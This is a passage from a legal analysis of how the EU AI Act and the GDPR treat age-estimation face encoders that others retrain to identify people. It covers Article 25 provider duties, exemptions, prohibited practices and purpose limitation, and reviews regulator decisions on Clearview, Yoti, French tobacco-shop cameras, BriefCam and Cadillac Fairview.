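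The shop might trigger the rule even without retraining anything. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers that a deployer who moves a general-purpose system into a high-risk field has probably modified its purpose. But the Act also treats use outside the intended purpose as misuse, and it does not specify when misuse becomes a new purpose. An employee who once compares two stored embeddings out of curiosity has probably only misused the system, while a shop that pays someone to train a new head would find it hard to deny that it has a new purpose.

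If the original system was already high-risk, like the call centre's emotion software, Article 25(1)(b) also makes the retrainer a provider. It covers substantial modifications, including those that change the purpose for which the original provider assessed the system. If the retrained network is instead an entirely new system, as Marshalkin argues, the retrainer is still its provider under the Act's ordinary definition, as long as they sell it or put it into service under their own name.

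Article 25 applies, however, only if the new use is high-risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) explains that the Annex III entry covers identification but not verification. Article 25 would therefore not apply if a shop retrained the camera only to check that a loyalty card belongs to the customer using it.

According to Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the delay to December 2027 also covers Article 25, so nobody becomes a provider through Article 25(1)(c) yet. Under Recital 39, if one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the cut-off date, the exception for existing systems also covers later units of the same, unchanged model. Sellers therefore have a reason to put a first unit on the market before that date.

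The European Commission has promised guidelines on when each part of Article 25(1) applies. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (December 2025) reported the plan, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission appears not to have published a draft of the Article 25 guidelines by early December 2026.

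### What the first provider still owes

Once someone else becomes the provider, Article 25(2) releases the first provider from that role, but only for the system whose purpose changed. The age camera company remains the provider of its other cameras. It must also help the new provider comply. The amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the help required: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

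The company can avoid this duty with one sentence, because Article 25(2) does not apply if the first provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sensible vendor of age estimators will include that sentence. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, an exclusion would not count if the vendor's own marketing contradicted it, and it would be odd to apply a lower standard here.

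This statement is not a safeguard, because it does not oblige the vendor to check what its customers do, keep embeddings out of their reach or measure how well its features identify people. Without the statement, the vendor would have to help the retrainer make the new face recogniser compliant, but that would not do much for the people on camera. They might benefit indirectly if the vendor knew about failures that the retrainer would otherwise miss, but a vendor that never tested its encoder on identity has none to report.

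Article 25(2) applies only when someone has changed an existing system, so if the retrained network is a new one, the vendor may have no obligations even without the statement. Marshalkin's description therefore favours the vendor.

### What component suppliers owe

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. If a company built a face recogniser on a licensed encoder, the encoder's developer would be such a supplier.

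Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2). Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses anyway, and that the duty should bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider for the high-risk system. The text does not require this narrow reading, and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, would benefit from it. But an encoder may pass through a cloud host and an intermediate developer before it ends up in a face recogniser. Its maker may not know this, and so could not sign an agreement with the recogniser's provider.

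Schnurr also suggests that the more a component shapes the finished system's risks, the more the provider may ask about it. The encoder determines most of what a recogniser can tell apart, so by that measure its developer would have to answer many questions.

The duty does not apply to suppliers who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they publish a general-purpose AI model. Other openly licensed models probably still qualify for this exemption, because it would not need to exclude general-purpose models unless models could be components. Someone could argue otherwise, since the amended paragraph lists "AI model" separately from components among the things suppliers provide, but not in the exemption.

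### Why a bare encoder may fall outside the definitions

The Act defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model and supplies it. A bare encoder may be neither, in which case the lab that published it is not a provider.

Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A file of weights can't do this without software to run it, and Article 3(68) refers to a downstream provider integrating a model into a system. An embedding of 512 numbers is also hardly a prediction until a head turns it into an age or a name. A company that runs the same encoder as an online matching service has a weaker case for saying that it doesn't supply an AI system, because its customers can act on the similarity scores.

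Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this depends on whether training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

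A typical age estimator is nowhere near that amount of computation. Suppose a network needs $10^{10}$ operations to process one photograph, training on a photograph costs three times as much, and the developer goes through ten million photographs 30 times. The total is

$$3 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{7} \times 30 \approx 10^{19}$$

or about one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Large general-purpose encoders come closer and may exceed it, but DINOv3 and CLIP do not meet the other criterion, because they produce embeddings and not text, images or video.

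This result is strange for DINOv3 because the Act's definition mentions self-supervision at scale, the method used to train DINOv3, and does not mention generating anything. A court could reasonably decide that DINOv3 is a general-purpose model despite the Commission's criteria.

If an encoder is neither a system nor a general-purpose model, Article 25(1)(c) cannot apply to the person who retrains it, because that rule requires a system already on the market or in service. This changes little for a company that builds and sells a face recogniser, since it is a provider anyway. The main effect is on the lab, which has no obligations as a provider and, if it used an open-source licence, probably none as a supplier either.

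### What the exemptions cover

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk systems and those covered by Article 5 or 50. The exemption would not cover a company that offered a retrained network for remote identification. A complete age estimator released under such a licence would still be subject to the duty to inform people under Article 50.

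Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Training new heads to measure what a network's features contain, as Marshalkin did, should normally qualify. But Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a shop could not rely on it to try out a recogniser on its customers. Companies and others have asked the Commission to clarify both exemptions, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

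Article 2(10) frees people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. It does not mention a provider's duties.

### Uses that the Act already prohibits

Article 5 prohibits certain practices regardless of the system's risk class, and eight of its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

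Article 5(1)(e) prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. This would clearly cover a company that used a retrained encoder to index millions of faces from social media. Storing embeddings and deleting the pictures would probably not exempt the company, because the prohibition concerns how it builds the database, regardless of format. A shop that ran its whole CCTV archive through an encoder to build a file of every visitor might also be covered, though it could argue that analysing its own footage is not scraping. The prohibition does not cover an employer with photographs of 30 staff members, because the employer is not scraping, or a stalker who collects pictures of one person, because that collection is targeted.

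Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the use of real-time remote identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. The prohibition does not cover a shop that scans customers for its own purposes, although it could if the shop did so on behalf of the police.

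A head that infers race or sexual orientation instead of identity would come under a separate prohibition, Article 5(1)(g).

The newest prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026, show that lawmakers can also hold the first provider responsible for what others do with its system. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Under Article 5(1a), a provider can be liable even if this was never the system's intended purpose. Liability arises if the system's capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has not taken adequate safeguards.

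The Act has no such rule for face recognition. If it did, the rule might cover a system that returned embeddings good enough to match faces directly. It could still miss the kind of retraining that Marshalkin tested, because training a new head might well count as significant technical modification.

### Four people with the same weights

Suppose four people or organisations each retrain the same age estimator to identify faces without the active involvement of the people being identified. The table shows their position under the AI Act, and their duties under the GDPR are separate.

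| Who retrains it | What they owe | Who else has duties | Where enforcement may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that resells it | A provider's duties from December 2027 | Customers, importers and distributors; the first provider, unless it ruled out high-risk use | The seller is abroad or disguises the purpose |
| A police force | The limits in Article 5 now; a provider's and a deployer's duties from December 2027 | The first provider, unless it ruled out high-risk use | Officers do not record their searches |
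| A hobbyist | Possibly a provider's duties from December 2027, but not a deployer's | In practice, nobody | The system runs on a private computer |
| A thief | The same as anyone else who does the same thing | In practice, nobody | Nobody knows who the thief is |

The Act is best suited to dealing with the company. If the company sells in the EU, the Act applies even if it is based elsewhere. Importers must check that the company has carried out the conformity assessment, and distributors must check for the CE marking, which declares that a product meets EU requirements. If authorities cannot reach the company, they can still act against businesses in the EU that import, sell or use the product. The Act works less well if the company sells the network as a general image-matching tool and lets customers discover what it can do with faces.

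A police force that builds a recogniser for its own use is both provider and deployer, because the definition of a provider includes public authorities. When it searches old footage for a suspect, Article 26(10) will require it to obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts. It must also document every use in the police file and report annually. A supervisor can inspect these records, but the rules depend on officers recording what they do. The Act does not apply to work done exclusively for national security.

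The Act's personal-use exemption covers only deployers, and its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Under a literal reading, a hobbyist who retrains an encoder at home to name strangers in photographs could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system and have to carry out a conformity assessment. A court might avoid this result by holding that a private person is not acting under a "name or trademark". Either way, an authority would be unlikely to find out about the retraining.

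Publishing the new head would be more serious, because anyone who downloaded it could then identify strangers from home. Placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts the file for free may not be placing it on the market, even if thousands of people download it.

The Act still applies to someone who steals the weights, because its definitions depend on what people do with a system, not on how they obtained it. A thief who sold the retrained recogniser would be its provider. Read literally, Article 25(2) would even require the victim to cooperate with the thief, unless the victim had ruled out high-risk use, but courts are unlikely to accept that reading. Because an age estimator is not high-risk, the Act does not require its maker to protect the weights or tell anyone that they were stolen.

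## How purpose limitation applies to a later use for identification

Marshalkin's other answer to the function creep objection is that the GDPR's purpose limitation already deals with it. Purpose limitation restricts the use of personal data, not the use of AI systems. The AI Act has a separate concept of intended purpose, but neither law requires an age estimator to be used only for its intended purpose.

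Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system states the system's intended purpose, which largely determines its risk class. Under the GDPR, the controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data) must specify a purpose by the time it collects the data, and that purpose limits what it may do with them. Suppose the vendor of an age camera rewrites the manual in March to say that the camera can also count repeat visits. The camera now has a new intended purpose, but a shop that filmed its customers in February still holds that footage for its original purpose. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects fundamental rights, which helps explain why the AI Act attaches a purpose to the product and the GDPR attaches one to people's data.

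### What the GDPR requires when the purpose changes

Purpose limitation is older than the GDPR. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) find a version of it in the Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973, which required a way for people to stop others from reusing information about them for a new purpose without their consent.

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR is more permissive. Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose is therefore acceptable if it is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) tells the controller to consider, among other things:

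- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, particularly its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, particularly whether they belong to the special categories in Article 9;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The controller can skip this assessment if the people concerned consent to the new purpose. It can also do so if an EU or national law provides for that purpose and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as preventing crime.

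Even if identification passes the compatibility test, the controller also needs an exception under Article 9 to make it lawful if the features can identify people. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026) warns against confusing the compatibility of purposes with lawfulness.

### A shop that wants to recognise returning customers

Suppose a shop in the EU installed an age camera a year ago and told customers that the camera only checks their age. The shop kept either the footage or one embedding per visitor, and now wants to use this data to recognise returning customers.

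The link between the two purposes is weak. The shop checks ages because it may not sell alcohol to minors, whereas it would recognise customers to advertise to them or to keep some of them out. Its best argument would be that a customer who passed the check last week should not have to repeat it. The EDPB has not been receptive to a similar idea online. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that platforms should avoid age checks that enable unambiguous identification, and that the Digital Services Act's duty to protect minors does not by itself justify permanently storing a user's age. These guidelines concern online platforms rather than shops, but keeping a file of customers' faces is more intrusive than storing their ages.

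The context also counts against the shop. Its customers stood in front of the camera to buy wine, and the shop had told them it would only estimate their age, so they had no reason to expect it to recognise them a year later.

The nature of the data is more debatable. The shop could argue that this factor is neutral, because its footage and embeddings were not special category data under Article 9 while it only estimated ages. However, the new use would turn features that can identify people into special category data, and it would be odd for a compatibility test to ignore that. The embeddings are also more sensitive than the footage, because the shop can search them without processing the old images again.

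The consequences can be more or less serious depending on why the shop wants to recognise people. A customer who sees a different advertisement may not mind much, but one whom the system mistakes for a shoplifter may have to leave the shop in front of the neighbours. The shop cannot defend itself by saying that an age estimator recognises faces poorly, because poor recognition makes such mistakes more likely.

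Safeguards would not help much. Encryption protects the file from a thief but not from the shop, which has the key. A file of embeddings without names may already count as pseudonymised, but the new purpose is to recognise the people in it. The shop could search only for customers who have signed up, but then it would be relying on their consent.

An authority would very probably find the new purpose incompatible for both the footage and the embeddings. A shop that recorded footage to deter theft and now wanted to look for known thieves would have a better case, because the purposes are related and customers expect security cameras. It would still need an exception under Article 9.

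The shop cannot practically rely on consent for the old data, because it does not know who last year's customers were and so cannot ask them. For the same reason, it could not easily meet its duty under Article 13(3) to tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it.

Training the new head raises a separate problem if the shop also uses its own customers' data for that, for instance by labelling embeddings with loyalty card numbers. Funta and Kohlenz observe in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect transaction histories or loyalty programme data for the explicit purpose of training models, and often try to reuse data they already have. The shop would need to assess this training as a further purpose, even if it never ran a search. It could avoid this assessment by training the head on a public dataset.

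Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the GDPR's purpose limitation "rather toothless", partly because controllers assess compatibility themselves against criteria that are "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". Their criticism of the procedure is fair, since nobody has to approve the shop's assessment in advance. But the criteria are clear enough that the shop could not plausibly meet them, and under Article 5(2) it must be able to show that it complies. The bigger difficulty is that an authority has to find out about the search before it can act.

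Purpose limitation also gives little protection to customers whom the shop has not filmed yet. If the shop put up a sign saying that the camera now recognises returning visitors, recognition would be one of the original purposes of all the data it collected from then on. This would be function creep, even though the shop would not be using any data for a purpose other than those it was collected for. The remaining obstacles would be Article 9 and the need for a lawful ground.

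### An outsider who has only the weights

Someone who has downloaded or copied the age estimator's weights may hold none of the shop's data. Suppose this outsider trains a new head on a research dataset and uses it to identify people in photographs from social media.

The five factors compare an old and a new purpose for the same data. The outsider has neither the customers' footage nor the developer's training photographs, so there is no earlier relationship with those people to consider and no old purpose to link to the new one. The outsider does have the weights, but if the weights are not personal data, Article 5(1)(b) does not apply to them. The purpose for which the developer collected its training photographs does not carry over to the weights.

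The GDPR still applies to the outsider, who becomes a controller by deciding why and how to process the new photographs. A controller needs a lawful ground, must generally inform the people in the pictures, and must respond if they ask for access or object. Identifying them also requires an exception under Article 9. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public", but a photograph does not qualify merely because anyone can see it. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling in which the test is whether the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data public.

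A private individual might claim the GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activities. The Court interprets it narrowly, and decided in *Ryneš* (2014) that it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street.

Purpose limitation does apply to the outsider's own photographs. If an employer photographed its staff for their badges and later uses those pictures to identify someone in an anonymous photograph, it is changing the purpose of the pictures. The five factors would probably count against this change, since employees depend on their employer and could lose their jobs. But an outsider who collects photographs to identify people has that purpose from the start, so there is no change to assess. The purpose must still be legitimate, and a stalker's purpose is not.

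The GDPR would apply to the outsider in the same way if they had used a purpose-built face recogniser such as ArcFace instead of an encoder originally meant to estimate ages.

The position changes somewhat if the weights contain personal data. The EDPB's opinion covers models that were trained unlawfully, which could include training on photographs collected for an incompatible purpose. If such a model still contains personal data and another organisation deploys it, authorities should consider whether that organisation properly checked how the developer obtained the data. If the model is anonymous, the developer's breach, even a serious breach of purpose limitation, should not affect the lawfulness of what others later do with the model. The GDPR then covers only the new personal data they process.

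### A purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close this gap by extending purpose limitation to trained models. In their example, a university hospital trains a model to predict psychiatric diagnoses from recordings of patients' voices. The patients consented to this for clinical research, and the hospital anonymises both the recordings and the model. It can then sell the model to an insurance company, which could use it to assess applicants who call its hotline. The GDPR applies when the insurer analyses a caller's voice, but applicants who want insurance often have little choice about consenting. According to heise online's *AI models*, one company already offers software to detect depression in job applicants from their voices.

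Purpose limitation applied to the patients' data and applies to the callers' data, but it does not apply to the model connecting them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore propose two rules. Under the first, a model could be trained, used and transferred only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Under the second, anyone who wanted to train a model on an existing dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove the purpose for which it was originally collected and keep to it.

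They would also require developers to register a model with a public authority if it could be put to high-risk secondary uses, whatever its original purpose. Unlike registration, the restriction on use would still depend on purpose, but it would bind everyone who received the model.

Under the rule, a developer who trained an encoder on photographs collected for age estimation could not sell it to somebody who wanted to recognise faces. An outsider who trained a new head on it for that purpose would break the rule before processing any stranger's photograph. The GDPR hardly covers this period before the model is used on anyone. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the law should start there, because a model that can reveal something about almost anyone gives its owner power over people who are not in the training data.

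The rule's effectiveness would depend on how precisely developers had to state their purposes. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give "medical care" as an example of a purpose. If developers could write "face analysis", that would cover both age estimation and recognition, and the rule would achieve nothing. A strict reading might make most general-purpose encoders unlawful, since people who put holiday pictures online did not do so to train CLIP or DINOv3. Computer-generated faces are not collected from anyone, so the rule would also need to define whose purpose counts for them.

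A more serious objection is that purpose limitation would be hard to enforce. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves complain of "gross enforcement deficits" in data protection, and model weights are at least as easy to copy as personal data. An authority could not see that somebody had trained a new head for a model on a private computer. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require anyone who reuses a model or dataset to account for its origin, so that the people affected would not have to trace it themselves. This could work well against an insurer or a retailer, which has auditors and something to lose, but it would hardly affect a stalker.

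Researchers have also long objected that purpose limitation prevents unexpected discoveries. According to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, most of the literature on big data considers it incompatible with purpose limitation. They reply that their rule would help research, because patients are more willing to volunteer their data if they can trust that the resulting models will not end up with an insurer. They would keep the GDPR's privileges for research but require models derived from research data to stay within research.

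This reply is persuasive for medical studies that depend on volunteers. It is less persuasive for open research on encoders, which relies on downloading other people's networks and using them for something new. Marshalkin's tests with new heads, for example, used most of the networks for something their developers had not intended. A strict version of the rule could prohibit the tests that show whether a model is dangerous, so it would need an exception for them. It would also make it harder to publish weights openly, since the publisher cannot control how others use them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would probably accept that, because they regard the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models as part of the problem.

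### What the EDPB's new guidelines add

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) contain one short paragraph on purpose limitation, which repeats the rule in Article 5(1)(b) and refers readers to Opinion 28/2024. That opinion does not analyse the compatibility test in Article 6(4) and leaves national authorities to decide how the test applies. Neither document therefore explains when a company may reuse data collected for one model to build another.

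Elsewhere in the draft, the EDPB makes the purpose fairly easy to state. A developer that has not yet decided how people will use its general-purpose model can describe why it is developing the model, for instance whether the aim is commercial or scientific. The EDPB also considers that an organisation that scrapes a dataset is not, in principle, responsible for what a separate developer does with it.

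One of the draft's examples could matter more for reuse than its paragraph about purpose. A company collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and does nothing to protect the training data or limit "the risks of unlawful or malicious reuse". The EDPB says this company cannot rely on legitimate interest, the legal ground that private developers most often use for scraping. By the same reasoning, a developer that scraped faces to train an encoder might have to consider how it could be misused before training it lawfully. This requirement would apply even if the weights turned out to be anonymous and the AI Act did not class the developer's product as high-risk.

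The example solves only part of the problem. It concerns generative AI, although the legal test is the same for other models. It would not affect a developer that used computer-generated faces or relied on consent. The EDPB also does not say whether what matters is reuse of the recordings or of the finished tool. The consultation closed at the end of October, and Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, does not expect a final version before the end of 2026.

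The EDPB and the European Commission are also preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, wrote in the week the European Parliament approved the AI Act's amendments that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. An EDPB legal officer said the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Roccia does not mention purpose limitation or how it relates to the AI Act's "intended purpose". The two bodies appear not to have published a draft by early December 2026.

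### Proposed changes on research and biometric data

The Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR would also change two of the rules that apply to the shop and the outsider. Purpose limitation covers only personal data, so the proposed narrower definition of personal data would narrow the principle too. The EDPB and EDPS oppose that definition but mostly welcome the changes on research and biometric data.

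Under the proposal, further processing for scientific research would count as compatible with the original purpose, whatever the result of the Article 6(4) test. This is a smaller change than it seems, because the GDPR already favours research. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, the EDPB's guidelines on research also presume compatibility and do not require the test.

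The definition of research therefore matters. The Commission's wording includes research that supports technological development and allows that research to serve a commercial interest. A company with a year of stored embeddings might claim that training a face recognition head on them was research. The EDPB and EDPS point out that product development is not necessarily scientific research. They would move the phrases on technological development and commercial interest from the definition to a recital, and would have the definition require a systematic method, independence, and verifiable and transparent results. An in-house project to recognise returning customers would have difficulty meeting those conditions, and using the finished head in the shop would not be research under either version.

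A university doing genuine research could still lawfully train an encoder on data collected for another purpose and publish anonymous weights. Purpose limitation would then not restrict how anyone reused them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's condition that such models stay within research is meant to prevent this, but the Commission's proposal on compatibility does not include that condition.

The proposed exception for biometric data is narrower. It would allow verification when the person concerned has sole control of the biometric data or of the means needed to use them. The EDPB and EDPS give the examples of a template stored only on a badge or smart card, and a template that cannot be used without a secret key held only by the person. They ask the legislators to delete a statement that such processing is unlikely to create significant risks, because it can still create them when done on a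 large scale.

A shop could perhaps use this exception for a loyalty scheme in which each customer's phone holds the template, but not to search its own file of visitors, because such a search is identification and the shop controls the file.

Another proposed exception covers special category data that end up in an AI system's training data incidentally. The EDPB and EDPS read it as excluding cases where the developer needs such data for its purpose, such as training a head to identify people. They also suggest that developers who cannot delete such data should have to prevent the data from being reused for other purposes.

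## How courts and regulators have judged systems that could be used to identify people

Courts and regulators have occasionally judged systems that could perhaps identify people, although the operators said the systems did something else. These decisions come from different legal systems and often depend on the facts of one product, so none settles how EU law treats an age estimator. They are still evidence of how authorities weigh what a system is for, what it can do, what data it stores and whether anyone needs the system.

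Clearview AI is the easy case because its face search engine exists to identify people. According to Marshalkin, the Italian and French data protection authorities each fined the company €20 million. The Italian authority found that Clearview had processed biometric data without a legal basis, and the French authority, the CNIL, described the stored embeddings as particularly sensitive biometric templates. Clearview had the intention to identify people, the ability to do so and a store of embeddings, so it is unclear from the fines whether any one of these three elements would have been enough on its own. In the other decisions, at least one of the three was missing or in doubt.

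### Yoti and the question the ICO left open

Yoti, a British company, sells an age estimator that deletes each image as soon as it has estimated an age. In November 2020 it joined the ICO's regulatory sandbox, an advisory programme for companies with new products, because it wanted to extend the tool to children aged 6 to 12. The question of biometric data came up during the sandbox work and was not part of the original plan.

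The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2022) concludes that Yoti's age estimation tool does not process special category data, because Yoti uses it to sort people by age without uniquely identifying them. This conclusion rests only on Yoti's purpose in using the tool. The ICO assumed, without deciding, that the tool's data are biometric under Article 4(14). It left a detailed assessment outside the project's scope, reasoning that the answer would make little difference to Yoti's duties once Article 9 did not apply.

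Because of that assumption, the conclusion would hold even if Yoti's features could identify people, so it does not support the claim that they cannot. The ICO's account of the technology came from Yoti, which explained that numbers pass through the network until it outputs an age, and that the network does not look for wrinkles or grey hair as a person would. The report describes no test of whether the numbers inside the network can be used to tell one face from another.

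The ICO had already applied the same reasoning to a system that could identify people. Onfido, an identity verification company, wanted to use face recognition data to study bias in its own technology. According to Biometric Update's *Onfido’s use of biometric data for bias research meets legal requirements*, the ICO concluded that these were not special category data as long as the research did not require Onfido to uniquely identify anyone. If the purpose of processing can take data from a working face recognition system outside Article 9, it can also do so for data from an age estimator.

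The Yoti project also led the ICO to change its guidance. The old version told organisations to comply with Article 9 whenever they used biometrics to learn about a person. The new version says that such use is likely to count as unique identification, but an organisation that disagrees can document its reasons and a risk analysis in its data protection impact assessment. If the organisation finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before starting. A vendor writing that analysis would have good reason to consider what an intruder could do with its features, although the ICO does not mention this.

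The ICO also quotes its opinion on live facial recognition, which treats every template that an operator compares with a watchlist as special category data, whether or not it matches. If a shop used its age camera to look for 30 banned customers, Article 9 would therefore cover the faces of everyone it checked.

Both sandbox reports are weaker precedents than a contested ruling would be, because the companies had volunteered and faced no opponent who could challenge their description of the technology.

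### Age cameras in French tobacco shops

Some French tobacconists installed cameras that scan customers' faces and show a green or red light depending on whether the customer seems old enough to buy cigarettes, alcohol or gambling products. Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025) explains that the makers designed the cameras not to store or record images or send them to outside servers. On 11 July 2025 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, nevertheless declared the cameras neither necessary nor proportionate.

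One reason the CNIL rejected AI age cameras in tobacco shops was that they can only estimate age "without certainty", as Lewis Silkin quotes it. If the tobacconist still has to ask for identity documents in doubtful cases, the camera adds surveillance without replacing the check. Marshalkin adds that the cameras analysed all customers continuously. PPC Land's *French data watchdog rejects AI age cameras in tobacco shops* also lists the risk of surveillance among the CNIL's reasons.

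This result was based on proportionality. According to Marshalkin, the CNIL did not decide whether the cameras process biometric data, and none of the reported reasons depends on whether their features could identify anyone. A camera running SSR-Net, whose features are nearly useless for recognising faces, would presumably have failed for the same reasons. The cameras failed even though they deleted everything immediately.

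The CNIL's position is hard to compare with the ICO's because Yoti's users start an online check themselves, whereas the tobacconists' cameras scanned whoever came in. A self-checkout camera that runs only when someone buys alcohol, and that customers can avoid by calling staff, would fall between the two. The CNIL also did not fine a particular shop. ActuIA's *The CNIL opposes the use of smart cameras to estimate customers' age* describes the CNIL's document as a position statement.

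### A face recognition function that the police had not asked for

BriefCam makes software that searches recorded video for targets such as a vehicle or a person who fits a description. French police services began using it in 2015. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the software could also recognise faces, and the CNIL opened an investigation the next month.

CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts that BriefCam added a face recognition function in a 2022 update without any request from the interior ministry. A gendarmerie intelligence unit told the inspectors that it had used the function once, during the riots of summer 2023. The unit played down the capability, saying that it was less effective than the face search in the police's own records system and more like a search for similar appearance, since it even accepted a photograph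 of someone taken from behind. The CNIL found that another ministry document seemed to contradict this account and to confirm that officers had used face recognition to look for a person in a video, and it held that this use was illegal.

The CNIL did not measure the function's accuracy. Its reasoning suggests that someone who has already searched for a face could not use the software's poor accuracy as a defence, which would weaken any argument that relies on the error rates required at borders.

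The CNIL also found a second breach, which did not depend on anyone having used the function. In February 2023, the head of the national police had issued an instruction prohibiting all face recognition modules. The CNIL considered this insufficient because the function seemed to be on by default and officers could still use it. The ministry had to prevent its use, for example by switching it off through an administrator account and setting up an automatic alert in case anyone switched it back on. Ideally, the CNIL wrote, the police would use the version without the function that BriefCam had announced in December 2023.

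Of all these decisions, this second finding comes closest to treating an unused capability as unlawful. The ministry breached Article 88 of the French data protection act, which restricts the *processing* of biometric data to identify people, although an idle function does not process anything. The CNIL reached this finding by applying the duty to build data protection into a system by design and by default, and the principle that a controller must make sure its processing does not rely on biometric data. The ministry was therefore responsible for a function that it had not ordered and, as far as is known, had used only once.

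However, the decision is narrower than a general capability test. The CNIL did not prohibit the software, and its *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024) confirms that investigators may use such tools on recorded footage if a magistrate authorises it. The ministry only had to remove or restrict one function, which was already built and which an officer could use without technical skill. An age estimator has no such function until somebody trains a new head or writes software to compare its features.

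Before the 2022 update, the software already had a function for finding people of similar appearance, which compared silhouettes with a photograph. The inspectors could not examine this function because the gendarmerie had uninstalled its equipment two months before they arrived. Features that recognise people only moderately well raise the same question of how much resemblance a search must capture before it becomes biometric identification.

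The CNIL acted after journalists reported on the software, although the police should have declared their use of it beforehand. The police sent the CNIL an impact assessment for one BriefCam product almost nine years after they started using it. The gendarmerie suspended its use of the software on 17 November 2023, three days after the Disclose report, according to a minister's answer published by the Assemblée nationale. Biometric Update's *Discrepancy in enforcement between biometric data protection in public, private sectors* reports that the ministry promised to comply with the CNIL's notice. The CNIL also inspected eight municipalities that used video analysis software and issued notices to six of them, but found no use of face recognition there.

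### Five million faces on a decommissioned server

Cadillac Fairview, one of the largest owners of shopping centres in North America, put cameras behind the glass of its electronic maps in Canada. In the summer of 2018, software in 12 centres estimated the age and gender of people looking at the maps. The practice became public after a visitor posted a photograph online of a screen showing the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer".

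The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), written with the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia, found that the company's software used FaceNet, a face recogniser, to turn each face into a list of numbers. The software overwrote the images within milliseconds but sent the numbers to a contractor, which stored them with the time, the location and the estimated age and gender. The contractor's server held 5,061,324 of these lists, and nobody could explain why because the programmer responsible had left. Cadillac Fairview had told investigators that the software only detected faces, worked in real time and kept nothing except anonymous estimates of age and gender.

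The commissioners found no evidence that anyone had tried to identify a visitor. They still classified the numbers as sensitive biometric information, because they came from a particular person's face, could distinguish that person from others and were of a kind that normally allows recognition. The company therefore needed express consent before a camera analysed anyone. Keeping the numbers without a purpose was a separate breach. The contractor had taken the server out of service, but that made no difference because the investigators could easily restart it.

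The first finding rested on what the system was capable of, and the second on the storage of the numbers. Deleting the numbers immediately would have avoided only the second breach, because the commissioners regarded even an image held for a few milliseconds as a collection of personal information. The lack of any plan to identify people was decisive for Yoti but did not help Cadillac Fairview. The two results do not contradict each other, because Canadian law has no equivalent of the purpose test in Article 9 of the GDPR.

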